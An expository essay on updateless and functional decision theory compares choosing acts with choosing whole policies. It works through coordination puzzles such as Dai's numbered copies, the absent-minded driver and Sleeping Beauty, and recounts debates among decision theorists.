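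The agent's policy specifies an amount to choose after heads and an amount to choose after tails. Choosing $20 after both is worth $20, choosing $10 after both is worth $10, and choosing different amounts is worth nothing. If the agent gives probability *q* to its simulated twin choosing $10, then choosing $10 is worth 10*q* and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*). These payoffs are double those in the button problem, so the lower amount is again better if *q* is above 2/3. A UDT 1.0 agent with that expectation chooses $10 whichever way the coin lands, as does its twin, while a UDT 1.1 agent always chooses $20.

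Ignoring the result of the coin toss does not help in the twin problem, even though the coin makes it look like counterfactual mugging. The payoff depends on both choices in exactly the same way after heads as after tails. An agent that has updated on heads therefore compares the same two quantities, 10*q* and 20(1 − *q*), as one that has not, provided it has the same beliefs about its twin. Updating makes no difference to the agent's choice, but choosing an act rather than a policy can cost it $10.

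Dai's problem can also take a form with only one agent. The agent could wake on two numbered days, forget the first by the second, and win if it chooses a different option on each day. Or it could see just one number, while a predictor works out what it would have chosen on seeing the other number and pays if the two choices differ. Each form has two observations and four policies, with the same payoffs as before, so the agent faces the same coordination problem.

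The agent's actual choice need not even affect the payoff. Suppose an agent will learn a digit, 0 or 1, and then choose act 0 or act 1. A predictor that knows the agent's source code but not the digit works out *x*, the probability that the agent chooses act 1 if the digit is 0, and *y*, the probability that it does so if the digit is 1. The agent's utility is:

x − 100 × (x − y)²

The best policy is to choose act 1 whatever the digit, so that *x* and *y* are both 1 and the utility is 1. Always choosing act 0 gives a utility of 0. If the agent can only choose an act outright, always choosing act 0 is a fixed point, because changing the act for digit 0 alone lowers the utility to −99 and changing it for digit 1 alone lowers it to −100. An agent that expects to choose act 0 for the other digit will therefore choose act 0 for this one too, even though changing both acts together would raise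 the utility by 1.

Randomising removes this trap. If *y* is 0, the agent can raise its utility slightly by setting *x* to 0.005, which gives 0.005 − 0.0025 = 0.0025. For any *y*, the best *x* is 0.005 higher, up to a maximum of 1, and for any *x*, the best *y* equals *x*. The only fixed point is then the best policy, with both probabilities at 1. An agent that started at 0 and adjusted the two probabilities in turn would need 200 rounds to reach it, whereas an agent comparing whole policies could choose it directly. Randomising doesn't help an agent stuck at two reds, because if the other press is certain to be red, any chance of pressing green lowers the expected payoff.

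### Broken ties and bad fixed points

A UDT 1.0 agent loses money in Dai's problem and in the button problem for different reasons. In Dai's problem, AB and BA are equally good, and the copies carry out parts of different policies. When both choose A, copy 1 is doing its part of AB and copy 2 its part of BA. The result, AA, is not a fixed point, because copy 1 would switch to B if it knew that copy 2 was choosing A. That knowledge alone might not help, because copy 2 has the same reason to switch, and if both switch, they match again on B.

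In the button problem, the agent follows a consistent but suboptimal policy. Pressing red on both tries is a strictly stable fixed point, because changing either press alone costs $5. If the agent knew exactly what it does on the other try, it would only be surer of pressing red. Demski and colleagues describe such an agent as stuck in a "locally-optimal but globally-suboptimal policy". An agent that says yea in every room in the donation problem with room numbers is stuck in the same way.

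When policies tie, the agent needs a convention that selects one of them. Any such convention works if every instance follows it. For the numbered copies, preferring BA would work as well as alphabetical order. If each copy instead tossed its own coin to choose between AB and BA, they would choose the same policy only half the time and average $5 each.

The formula for UDT 1.1 is therefore incomplete for Dai's problem, because two policies tie for the highest expected utility and the formula doesn't specify which one to follow. The copies win because they run the same code and so break the tie the same way. Two programs by different authors might break it differently. If Omega labelled the players with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2, one program might list spades first and the other clubs. Each program could then choose a different one of the two best policies, in which case both players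 would make the same choice and lose.

Machine learning researchers meet a similar difficulty when they train programs to cooperate. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that people who reason independently can often find compatible policies, but programs trained separately, each by playing with itself, often learn incompatible ones. They study a version of the problem in which the players can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for their actions and observations. Without common labels, players who all follow an instruction such as "take the first policy in alphabetical order" may still choose different policies.

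A tie-breaking rule cannot help a UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red, because the agent does not value the two acts equally. At *q* = 0.75, red is worth $3.75 and green $2.50. The agent needs to compare policies that differ at both tries at once. A UDT 1.1 agent does this and finds that pressing green twice is worth $10 and pressing red twice is worth $5, so it presses green without needing a convention.

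A convention alone doesn't solve the button problem, because UDT 1.0 would keep to whichever rule the agent was sure it followed. If the rule were "always press green", the agent would value green at $10 and red at nothing, so it would press green. But if the rule were "always press red", it would press red. In Dai's problem, the choice between AB and BA can be arbitrary because they are worth the same, but with the buttons, somebody has to compare the payoffs before choosing the rule, which is the step UDT 1.1 adds.

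A small change to Dai's problem removes the tie between policies but makes one of them a bad fixed point. Suppose AB pays each copy $12 while BA still pays $10, so AB is the only best policy. Copy 1 gives probability *q* to copy 2 choosing B. It values A at 12*q* and B at 10(1 − *q*), so it chooses A if *q* is above 5/11, or about 0.45. Copy 2 has the same threshold for choosing B, applied to the probability that copy 1 chooses A. If both probabilities are 1/2, the extra $2 leads both copies to AB. But an agent that strongly expects to follow BA will follow it, confirming its expectation and receiving $10 instead of $12.

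Some problems require both remedies. In one, the numbered copies have a third option, C, which pays them $4 each if both choose it. They still receive $10 each if one chooses A and the other B, and nothing for any other combination. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent is convinced that its copies always choose alike. In the button problem, this belief would have led it to press green, because it would have compared two greens with two reds. Here it values A and B at $0 and C at $4, so both copies choose C, and the belief turns out to be true. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all nine policies. AB and BA tie for best at $10, and a shared tie-breaking rule selects one of them.

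## Can reasoning about copies find the best policy without choosing it as a whole?

Dai took his problem of the two numbered copies as a sign that logical correlation may not be enough to coordinate an agent even with itself. Vladimir Nesov disagreed. He thought each copy could decide for itself while treating the other as part of its environment. He also objected to Dai's assumption that whatever copy 1's choosing A implies about copy 2, its choosing B must imply the opposite. Copy 1 makes only one choice, and a false supposition implies anything, so the two implications need not be opposites. In practice the agent has probabilities for such statements, and Nesov saw no reason for them to be symmetrical.

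Dai replied that something in the algorithm would then have to treat the two options differently, but he could find nothing in UDT 1.0 that did.

### An agent built to win

McAllister's formal version of UDT 1.0 leaves the mathematical intuition, M, for the designer to supply. In the discussion with Dai and Nesov, he used that freedom to construct an agent that solves Dai's problem. Its M is certain about everything:

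| Copy | Supposes that it chooses | Is certain that the other copy chooses | Expects each copy to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | $10 |
| 1 | B | B | $0 |
| 2 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | A | $10 |

Copy 1 therefore chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each receives $10. Their beliefs about each other are also true. McAllister added that these beliefs would stay true even if someone intervened to make copy 1 choose B, because copy 2 would still choose B and both would get nothing, as copy 1 expected.

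Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had picked the winning acts first and then assumed that the agent's intuition already included them. A designer can make a UDT 1.0 agent do anything by adjusting M, so the same method can also show that some agent makes the worst possible choice. For example, if M makes each copy certain that the other chooses B, both choose A and get nothing, even though they follow the UDT 1.0 rule just as McAllister's agent does.

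McAllister answered by looking for conditions that would single out a winning M without mentioning which acts win. He proposed three:

- M is certain what follows from each act.
- The agent gets the utility it expects from the act it chooses.
- If someone changed the agent's act at one observation and left the rest of its behaviour alone, the result would be the one M had assigned to that act.

An M that is certain about everything must specify what copy 2 does if copy 1 chooses A or B, and what copy 1 does if copy 2 chooses A or B. Each of these four cases has two possible answers, so there are 16 such intuitions. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, six of them lead the copies to choose different options and ten lead them to choose the same one. Only two of the 16 satisfy McAllister's conditions. One produces AB and the other BA, and both win.

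The conditions succeed here for a reason that doesn't carry over to other problems. Together, they require each copy to be right about what the other does and to hold it fixed while comparing its own acts. Each copy then makes its best reply to the other's choice, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Dai's problem has only two equilibria in which neither copy randomises, AB and BA, and they happen to be the two best policies. In the problem with the red and green buttons, an agent also meets all three conditions if it is certain that it presses red on the other try, whatever it does on this one. It collects $5 when it could have had $10. McAllister's conditions therefore guarantee an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best policy. He was not optimistic that his approach would work in general.

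Nesov also doubted that M should be certain. He thought of mathematical intuition as a general algorithm applied to every problem, so a designer can pick the algorithm but can't pick its output for each problem. To be certain that copy 2 chooses B, the algorithm would have to infer it from the problem statement, and Nesov did not see how it could. He expected such an algorithm to be uncertain, though it might lean slightly one way, perhaps enough to settle the choice.

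A small lean can be enough, as the lopsided prior for Dai's problem showed, but it has to connect the numbers with the letters. Suppose the intuition favours A only because A comes first in the alphabet. Each copy then expects the other to choose A, so both choose B and get nothing. Nesov suggested that the difference between "1" and "2" breaks the symmetry through details of the agent's reasoning that Dai's description of UDT leaves out. He may be right, but nobody in the exchange showed why those details would push copy 1 towards one option and copy 2 towards the other.

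McAllister's construction shows that a UDT 1.0 agent can solve Dai's problem. But Dai's complaint was that the rule gives a designer no reason to expect success, and one well-chosen example doesn't answer that.

UDT 1.1 also depends on an unspecified M, but its designer has to supply less in Dai's problem. In McAllister's formalism, the M of a UDT 1.1 agent takes a whole policy as its input, and a policy in Dai's problem fixes what both copies do. Any M that respects the supposition "the algorithm implements AB" must therefore imply that each copy receives $10. The supposition "copy 1 chooses A" leaves open what copy 2 does, so the designer of a UDT 1.0 agent has to supply a further belief about copy 2. Both kinds of agent still need a view about some other things, such as how accurate Omega is in counterfactual mugging.

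Dai also asked whether McAllister's conditions could help two agents who are identical except in what they want. Suppose both get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose different options, one gets 4 and the other gets 5, depending on who chose which. McAllister's reasoning would again leave two outcomes, but now each agent prefers a different one, and an alphabetical rule would decide who gets 5.

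### Proofs instead of probabilities

Two people can disagree indefinitely about what a UDT 1.0 agent would do as long as nobody knows how mathematical intuition works. Vladimir Slepnev preferred versions of the two rules without probabilities, in which the agent searches for proofs about its own behaviour and the world's. He described them in a debate with Abram Demski under his post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*.

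A proof-based UDT 1.0 agent receives an observation, looks for theorems of the form "if all my instances with this observation do *a*, the utility is *u*", and performs the act with the highest proven utility. A proof-based UDT 1.1 agent instead looks for theorems of the form "if all my instances follow policy π, the utility is *u*". It finds the policy with the highest proven utility and performs the act that policy assigns to its observation.

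In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, both agents take one box. The predictor runs the agent's code on the observation the agent will have, so the agent can trace the program and prove that taking one box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000. But "if I do *a*, the utility is *u*" is true for every *u* when the agent does not do *a*, so an agent that first proved it would take both boxes could then prove that taking one box is worth nothing, or any other amount. The designer therefore has to set up the proof search so that the agent can't prove what it will do before it has compared its options.

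In Dai's problem, the proof-based UDT 1.0 agent that observes the number 1 cannot prove what choosing A pays. The payoff of S(1) = A depends on S(2), and the agent's supposition covers only instances that observe 1. The UDT 1.1 agent supposes the whole policy AB, and the proof that this pays $10 is short. Slepnev added that the tie between AB and BA does not cause the failure. Even if both copies preferred AB to BA, the UDT 1.0 agent would find no proof about choosing A alone. An agent that uses probabilities could solve that version if it thought the other copy equally likely to choose either option.

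### Slepnev's two games

The debate began when Slepnev argued that, in a game where the players are not copies but all have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives them all the highest expected utility they could have. A player can therefore use UDT without first proving that the others run the same algorithm. Demski objected that a player who only does their part in some equilibrium may end up in a poor one. He thought this made Slepnev's proposal more like UDT 1.0, because the move to UDT 1.1 is what selects a good equilibrium. Slepnev answered that UDT 1.1 isn't about selecting equilibria, and offered two games as evidence.

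In the matching game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. Each wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The players need to select between a good equilibrium and a bad one, yet Slepnev said that UDT 1.0 can solve the game. If Alice and Bob run the same procedure on the same observation, each proves that pressing 2 yields $200 and pressing 1 yields $100, and so presses 2.

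In the obedience game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Both obeying is the only equilibrium, so the players don't have to select among equilibria, but Slepnev said that this game needs UDT 1.1. An agent told to press button 1 looks for a proof that "if everyone who is told to press button 1 complies, the utility is $500". No such proof exists, because the other player may have been told to press button 2. A UDT 1.1 agent considers the policy "press whichever button I am told to press", proves that it yields $500, and obeys.

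Slepnev concluded that UDT 1.1 makes more equilibria reachable. An agent may be able to reach several equilibria without UDT 1.1, as in the matching game, but in other games it may need UDT 1.1 to reach the only equilibrium.

Demski did not see why the obedience game should trouble UDT 1.0. He said it is better to obey unless obeying is negatively correlated with the other player's obeying. Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the other player's obeying and treats the two choices as independent. Obeying is worth 500*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 + 400*p*, and disobeying is worth 100*p*. Obeying is therefore better by 100 + 300*p*, which is at least $100 whatever *p* is. So UDT 1.0 agents that use probabilities obey, and both players win $500.

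Demski didn't need his exception, because obeying brings at least $100 whatever the other player does, and disobeying brings at most $100. If the agent were certain that the other player would do the opposite of whatever it did, both acts would bring $100. Otherwise, obeying is strictly better.

These bounds also suggest a way to fix the proof-based agent. It cannot prove exactly what obeying yields, but it can prove that obeying yields at least $100 and that disobeying yields at most $100. An agent that compared ranges like these when it could not find exact values would obey without considering a policy. The obedience game is therefore a good reason to let the agent compare ranges, but only a weak reason to make it choose whole policies. Dai's problem is a stronger reason to choose whole policies, because each option there might yield $0 or $10, so comparing ranges doesn't help.

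The matching game is also less simple than Slepnev suggested. UDT 1.0 solves it because Alice and Bob have the same observation. If Alice knows she is Alice and Bob knows he is Bob, supposing that "everyone who observes being Alice presses 2" leaves Bob's act open. Alice then faces the problem with the red and green buttons at higher stakes, and she presses 1 if she is sure enough that Bob will. Demski similarly said that UDT 1.0 wins the matching game through an assumption about how the players' acts are correlated, and that nothing in the rule ensures the agent will believe in that correlation.

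| Problem | Proof-based UDT 1.0 (exact values) | UDT 1.0 with independent probabilities | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game, same observation | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Matching game, players know their names | No proof | $200 or less, depending on the prior | $200 |
| Obedience game | No proof | $500 | $500 |
| Dai's numbered copies | No proof | $10 or $0, depending on the prior | $10 |

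Slepnev and Demski were each right about a different kind of agent. A proof-based UDT 1.0 agent that cannot evaluate its acts cannot reach any equilibrium, good or bad, so the change to UDT 1.1 makes equilibria reachable, as Slepnev said. An agent that uses probabilities can always evaluate its acts, but it may settle into a bad equilibrium that its own expectations support. For that agent, UDT 1.1 selects among equilibria, as Demski said. Slepnev granted that the difference might become less clear once probabilities are introduced, and that the only way to find out was to formalise mathematical intuition.

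He also drew a practical rule from his post. In a game where everyone has the same utility function, a player should follow the simplest equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and stick to it however their beliefs change during play. Slepnev had said for years that nobody could use UDT in real life, because they would have to prove detailed theorems about other people's minds. This rule needs no such theorems, because the players have no incentive to cheat one another and can use simplicity as a tie-breaker, provided they agree on what is simple.

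The rule still depends on what the others do. One reader brought up Psy-Kosh's donation problem, where a lone "nay" does harm if the other deciders have all settled on "yea". Slepnev accepted the reader's suggestion that a player is justified in assuming that the others use UDT, though this is a weaker result than not needing the assumption. He remained unsure of the whole idea. Demski hoped for more from oracles that pick good equilibria, even between agents with different aims. Slepnev's rule finds the best policy without reasoning about copies, but it chooses the policy as a whole.

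### Functional decision theory

The same disagreement came up again over functional decision theory (FDT), which many readers know better than UDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best consequences. FDT resembles UDT in most respects, but the version in that paper has the agent compare acts. Slepnev thought this made it a downgrade from UDT, and in the debate with Demski he called it mystifying that Yudkowsky had gone back to UDT 1.0.

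In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT does compare policies. They write that this "makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas", but not in any problem the paper discusses. They don't say there whether it could also matter to an agent on its own, but later in the paper they say that, as far as they can tell, it matters only when there are several agents. So they left policies out to keep the exposition simple, and Slepnev's objection is really to the reason they gave.

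Nate Soares defended that reason in reply to Slepnev. He said he knew of no case that required choosing a policy but did not involve some kind of coordination between agents. He also said that not updating on observations accounts for much of what he had once credited to choosing policies.

His own earlier work, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), gives the example of a blackmailer who can predict an agent from its source code. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent should instead choose the best policy, which is to refuse, because the blackmailer then does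 not release the virus.

But the agent has only one observation to respond to, the released virus, so here choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. A UDT 1.0 agent expects to lose $100 million if it pays. It expects to lose nothing if it refuses, because it still counts the world in which the virus never appears, so it refuses. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that an agent choosing policies can always imitate one that updates, but not vice versa. This is an argument against updating, and it doesn't favour UDT 1.1 over UDT 1.0.

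A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes supports Soares's defence in a case with two observations. The predictor puts $1 million in box B if it expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in box A. The agent may see box B full or empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the four policies have these values:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
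|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

A UDT 1.0 agent that sees box B full finds that taking only B is better by about $979,000 or $980,000, depending on what it would do if the box were empty. If it sees box B empty, it finds that taking both is better by $10 or $990. In each case it chooses the act that the best policy prescribes, whatever it believes about its other act, provided it doesn't take one act as evidence about the other. Not updating accounts for its entire gain over an agent that updates on a full box, which takes both boxes and can expect to find box B empty 99% of the time.

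Slepnev replied that coordination between agents is only one form of a wider problem. If amnesia or a predictor replaces the second copy in a problem like Dai's, there is only one agent, but the winning policy stays the same. Another participant contributed the problem whose payoff is x − 100 × (x − y)², in which a predictor considers what the agent would do after learning either digit.

Soares then conceded that "only matters in multi-agent dilemmas" was wrong and made the weaker claim that choosing a policy matters only in problems that can be recast as problems with several agents. He meant problems in which the instances of the agent can win only by coordinating, in effect, before any of them sees its observation. Dai's problem requires this coordination, but the transparent version of Newcomb's problem does not, because each instance can improvise once it knows its situation.

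The weaker claim is hard to dispute because it is almost true by definition. An agent needs to choose a whole policy when it cannot safely choose the parts separately, and that is nearly what Soares means by a problem with several agents. His test is still useful for sorting problems, but it gives no reason to leave policies out of the theory, since a single agent can face problems of either kind.

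Choosing acts also leaves FDT with the gap that McAllister and Nesov argued about. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent imagine a different output of its decision function, change everything that depends on that output, and hold the rest fixed. They compare copies to two working calculators, which must give the same answer to the same sum. Copy 1 can therefore infer what another copy with the number 1 would do. In Dai's problem, however, the other copy has a different number, and calculators working on different sums need not give the same answer. Copy 1 needs a belief about the other copy's output if it holds that output fixed, and needs to know how the output would change if it lets it vary.

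The agent is also supposing something logically impossible, since a function has only one output for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also notes that a full statement of the theory would have to specify how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under such suppositions. The version of FDT that compares policies also needs such an account to work out how a predictor would respond to a policy the agent does not follow. But this version doesn't need one for Dai's two copies, because each supposition already includes what both copies do.

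## Is each step of the best policy also the best act, and does the converse hold?

An agent that chooses one act at a time can miss the best policy, as the numbered copies and the red and green buttons show. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves that, in a wide class of problems, an agent already following the best policy cannot find a better act by considering one of its acts alone, even if it updates and reasons causally. But in the same problems, an agent can also follow a policy that is far from the best and find no single act to improve.

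### Taylor's theorem

Taylor's problems take place in a memoryless environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation that depends on the environment's state, though several states can produce the same observation. The agent acts, the environment moves to a new state (perhaps with some randomness), and this repeats until the environment reaches a final state, which has a utility. The agent forgets everything between steps, so its policy depends only on its current observation. The policy can give each act a probability instead of naming a single act.

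A predictor that works by running a copy of the agent fits into this framework. The copy's choice then counts as another state in which the agent acts. If predictors work this way, the framework covers counterfactual mugging and both versions of Newcomb's problem.

When several states look alike, the agent needs probabilities for which one it is in. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each state by the number of times the agent expects to be in it. Suppose the agent is certain to be in one state once and has an even chance of also being in an identical-looking state once. The weights are 1 and 0.5, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The probabilities depend on the policy, because the agent's actions affect which states it reaches next.

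A causal reasoner considers changing what it does now while everything it does at other times stays the same. Let N(s) be the expected number of times the agent is in state *s* under policy π, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of doing *a* in *s* this once and following π afterwards. The policy is locally optimal if, whenever it gives act *a* some probability at observation *o*, this holds for every other act *b*:

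sum over states s that look like o of N(s) × Q(s, a) ≥ sum over the same states of N(s) × Q(s, b)

Dividing both sides by the sum of the weights would turn each N(s) into a probability. Taylor leaves out the division so that the condition also makes sense for an observation that never occurs.

The proof considers a small change to the policy. Suppose the best policy sometimes does *a* at *o*, but *b* has the larger sum. Now move a small amount of probability, ε, from *a* to *b* at that observation. On each visit to a state *s* that looks like *o*, this changes the agent's expected utility by about ε × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]. Over the whole run, the expected change is:

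ε × sum over states s that look like o of N(s) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

Runs in which the change takes effect more than once add terms in ε² and higher powers, but if ε is small enough, these cannot outweigh the first term. So the new policy is better than the old one, which contradicts the assumption that the old one was best.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice by simulating the agent after tails. The real and simulated requests look the same and each has a weight of 0.5, so the weighted sum for paying is $45, the same as its value before the toss. A CDT agent that recognizes it might be the simulation therefore pays, provided it cares what the real agent receives. Taylor's framework assumes that it does, by attaching utility only to final states.

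Taylor left open how to extend the theorem to problems that do not separate the agent from its environment so cleanly, such as one in which the agent simulates the predictor.

### The absent-minded driver

A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that the result already appears in the 1997 paper in which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver. The driver's route home has two exits that look the same, and at either one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

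If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always drives on, he gets 1. He can do better by driving on with some probability *p* at each exit, which gives him a chance of leaving at the second. The value of this policy is:

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

We can apply the local condition to the driver's choice at an exit. He is certain to reach the first exit and reaches the second with probability *p*. If he drives on at the first, he leaves at the second with probability 1 − *p*, for a payoff of 4, and passes it with probability *p*, for a payoff of 1. Driving on at the first exit is therefore worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*.

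| | Weight | Value of leaving now | Value of driving on now |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first exit | 1 | 0 | 4 − 3p |
| At the second exit | p | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 4p | 4 − 2p |

The two sums are equal at *p* = 2/3. If he expects to drive on less often than that, driving on is better now, and if he expects to drive on more often, leaving is better. So the only policy he has no reason to depart from is the one he would have planned before setting out.

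Piccione and Rubinstein argued, as Battigalli (1997) reports, that the best plan need not be time consistent, even though the decision maker's preferences over outcomes never change. This inconsistency is easiest to see if the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then to drive on, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to be worth 2. Taylor's theorem does not cover this driver, because its proof needs a policy that can change by a small amount.

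A driver who can randomise also wants to change his plan if he combines these probabilities with evidential reasoning. At *p* = 2/3, he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second. Suppose he keeps those probabilities but assumes that a new probability *r* of driving on would apply at both exits. His expected payoff is then 3/5 × (4*r* − 3*r*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*r*), which is highest at *r* = 1/3. He has counted the longer journeys twice, first by giving them extra weight because they contain two exits, then by letting one decision control both exits. A causal reasoner gives them the same extra weight but treats the decision as changing only one act.

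### Three fixed points

The converse of Taylor's theorem would be that a policy is best if each of its acts is best. Changing the driver's payoffs to 1, 0 and 2 refutes this. The value of driving on with probability *p* is now 1 − *p* + 2*p*², and the best policy is to drive on at both exits, which yields 2.

| | Weight | Value of leaving now | Value of driving on now |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first exit | 1 | 1 | 2p |
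| At the second exit | p | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | | 1 | 4p |

Driving on is better than leaving if *p* is above 1/4 and worse if *p* is below it. The driver therefore has no reason to change just one act under three policies, *p* = 0, *p* = 1/4 and *p* = 1.

| Probability of driving on | Sum for leaving | Sum for driving on | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
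| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A driver who always leaves is sure that he is at the first exit, because he never reaches the second. If he drove on this once, he would leave at the next exit and get nothing, so he leaves now and gets 1.

The policy with *p* = 1/4 is worse than every other policy, yet it also passes the test. Taylor's condition depends only on the rate at which the policy's value changes with *p*, and that rate is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The value is at its minimum when *p* = 1/4, so the driver is indifferent between his two acts there.

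In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proved that every act a policy might choose is best for a causal reasoner with SIA probabilities if and only if the policy is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point. Such a point satisfies the standard first-order condition for a maximum when the variables have to stay within limits (here, the probabilities of the acts at each observation must add up to 1). The result holds because the rate at which a policy's value changes as an act becomes more likely at a given observation equals the expected number of times the agent meets that observation, multiplied by the act's expected utility for such a reasoner. The best policy always meets this condition, but a poor policy can meet it too.

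### One instance, one observation or the whole policy

The causal driver chooses only for himself at this exit, while a UDT 1.0 driver chooses for every instance with the same observation. The UDT 1.0 driver compares "I leave when I see an exit", which is worth 1, with "I drive on when I see an exit", which is worth 2, so he drives on. He cannot get stuck on leaving, because he has no other choices to form expectations about. A policy here specifies only what he does at this one observation, so a UDT 1.1 driver makes the same comparison.

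UDT 1.0 succeeds here because the exits look alike. If signs numbered them, a UDT 1.0 driver who was sure he would leave at exit 2 would leave at exit 1 instead, since leaving at exit 1 is worth 1 and leaving at exit 2 is worth 0. His expectation of leaving at exit 2 is less secure than its counterpart in the numbered-buttons problem, because driving on at exit 2 raises his expected value by 2 times the probability that he passes exit 1. He is therefore willing to plan on leaving at exit 2 only if he is certain that he will never reach it.

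Tewolde and colleagues also describe a problem in which all three units of choice give different results. The agent chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it faces the same decision again and cannot tell that this is the second time. If it chooses R, it then chooses between X and Y, and can tell that this is a different decision. It receives 5 for choosing L, then R, then X. It receives 1 for choosing R immediately and then Y, and nothing for any other sequence. If *l*, *r*, *x* and *y* are the probabilities of choosing L, R, X and Y, the value of a policy is 5*lrx* + *ry*.

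| Policy | Value | No better act for one instance | No better choice for one observation | No better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, and X if asked | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that always chooses C cannot gain by changing one act, because it needs both an L and an R to earn the 5. If it changes its probabilities everywhere it faces that decision, it can choose L half the time and R half the time, which raises its expected payoff to 1.25. An agent that follows "R, then Y" cannot gain by changing its probabilities for only one of its decisions. R is its best choice as long as it sticks to Y. If it sticks to R, it never earns the 5, so Y is its best choice. To gain, it has to change what it does at both observations together.

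A UDT 1.0 agent that is sure of following the rest of the policy is in the position described by the test for one observation, while UDT 1.1 applies the test for the whole policy. Tewolde and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, state that every best policy passes the test for one observation, and that every policy that passes that test also passes the test for one instance. The tests for one instance and one observation differ only if the agent can meet the same observation twice in one run. Without such repetition, some best policy gives every observation a definite act, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) restates this 1992 result of Koller and Megiddo.

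### Evidential reasoning and Sleeping Beauty

An evidential reasoner already chooses for all instances of itself that make the same observation, because it treats its own act as evidence of theirs. The absent-minded driver went wrong when he combined this reasoning with the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for assigning self-locating probabilities, which are an agent's probabilities for where or when in the world it is. Evidential reasoning therefore needs a different rule for these probabilities.

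Philosophers mostly discuss these rules through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember waking on Monday. "Thirders" think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, as SIA implies, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin.

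Suppose at each awakening someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. A policy of accepting gains 10 after heads and loses 20 over two awakenings after tails, so it has an expected value of −5. The table shows how she values accepting when she wakes.

| | Causal: accepts only now | Evidential: accepts at every awakening |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0 | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 |
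| Thirder | 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10 = −3.33 | 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 20 = −10 |

The evidential halfer calculates the policy's exact value, −5. The causal thirder calculates the value per awakening, −3.33, and multiplying this by the 1.5 awakenings Beauty can expect also gives −5. The evidential thirder counts the second awakening twice. She rightly refuses this bet, but she would also refuse one that gained 30 after heads and lost 10 at each awakening after tails, although a policy of accepting it is worth 5.

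The causal halfer is indifferent to the original bet, and she accepts it if it is made slightly more favorable. Christopher Hitchcock used this in 2004 to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that are certain to lose money overall. On Sunday, Beauty also buys a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails, so she loses 5 overall however it lands.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) reports Rachael Briggs's proof that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books if Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Halfers can therefore answer Hitchcock by giving up causal decision theory (CDT). *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) does this, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

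Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on Taylor's post, extended the evidential result to agents that face several different observations. His agent considers only the histories in which its current observation occurs, and divides each history's probability equally among the instances that have that observation. When it considers an act, it supposes that all of those instances perform it, so their shares add up to the history's full probability and the division doesn't affect the choice. The agent therefore chooses the act that would most improve its policy if it changed only its response to that observation. No such change can improve a best policy, but the same is true of some policies that aren't best.

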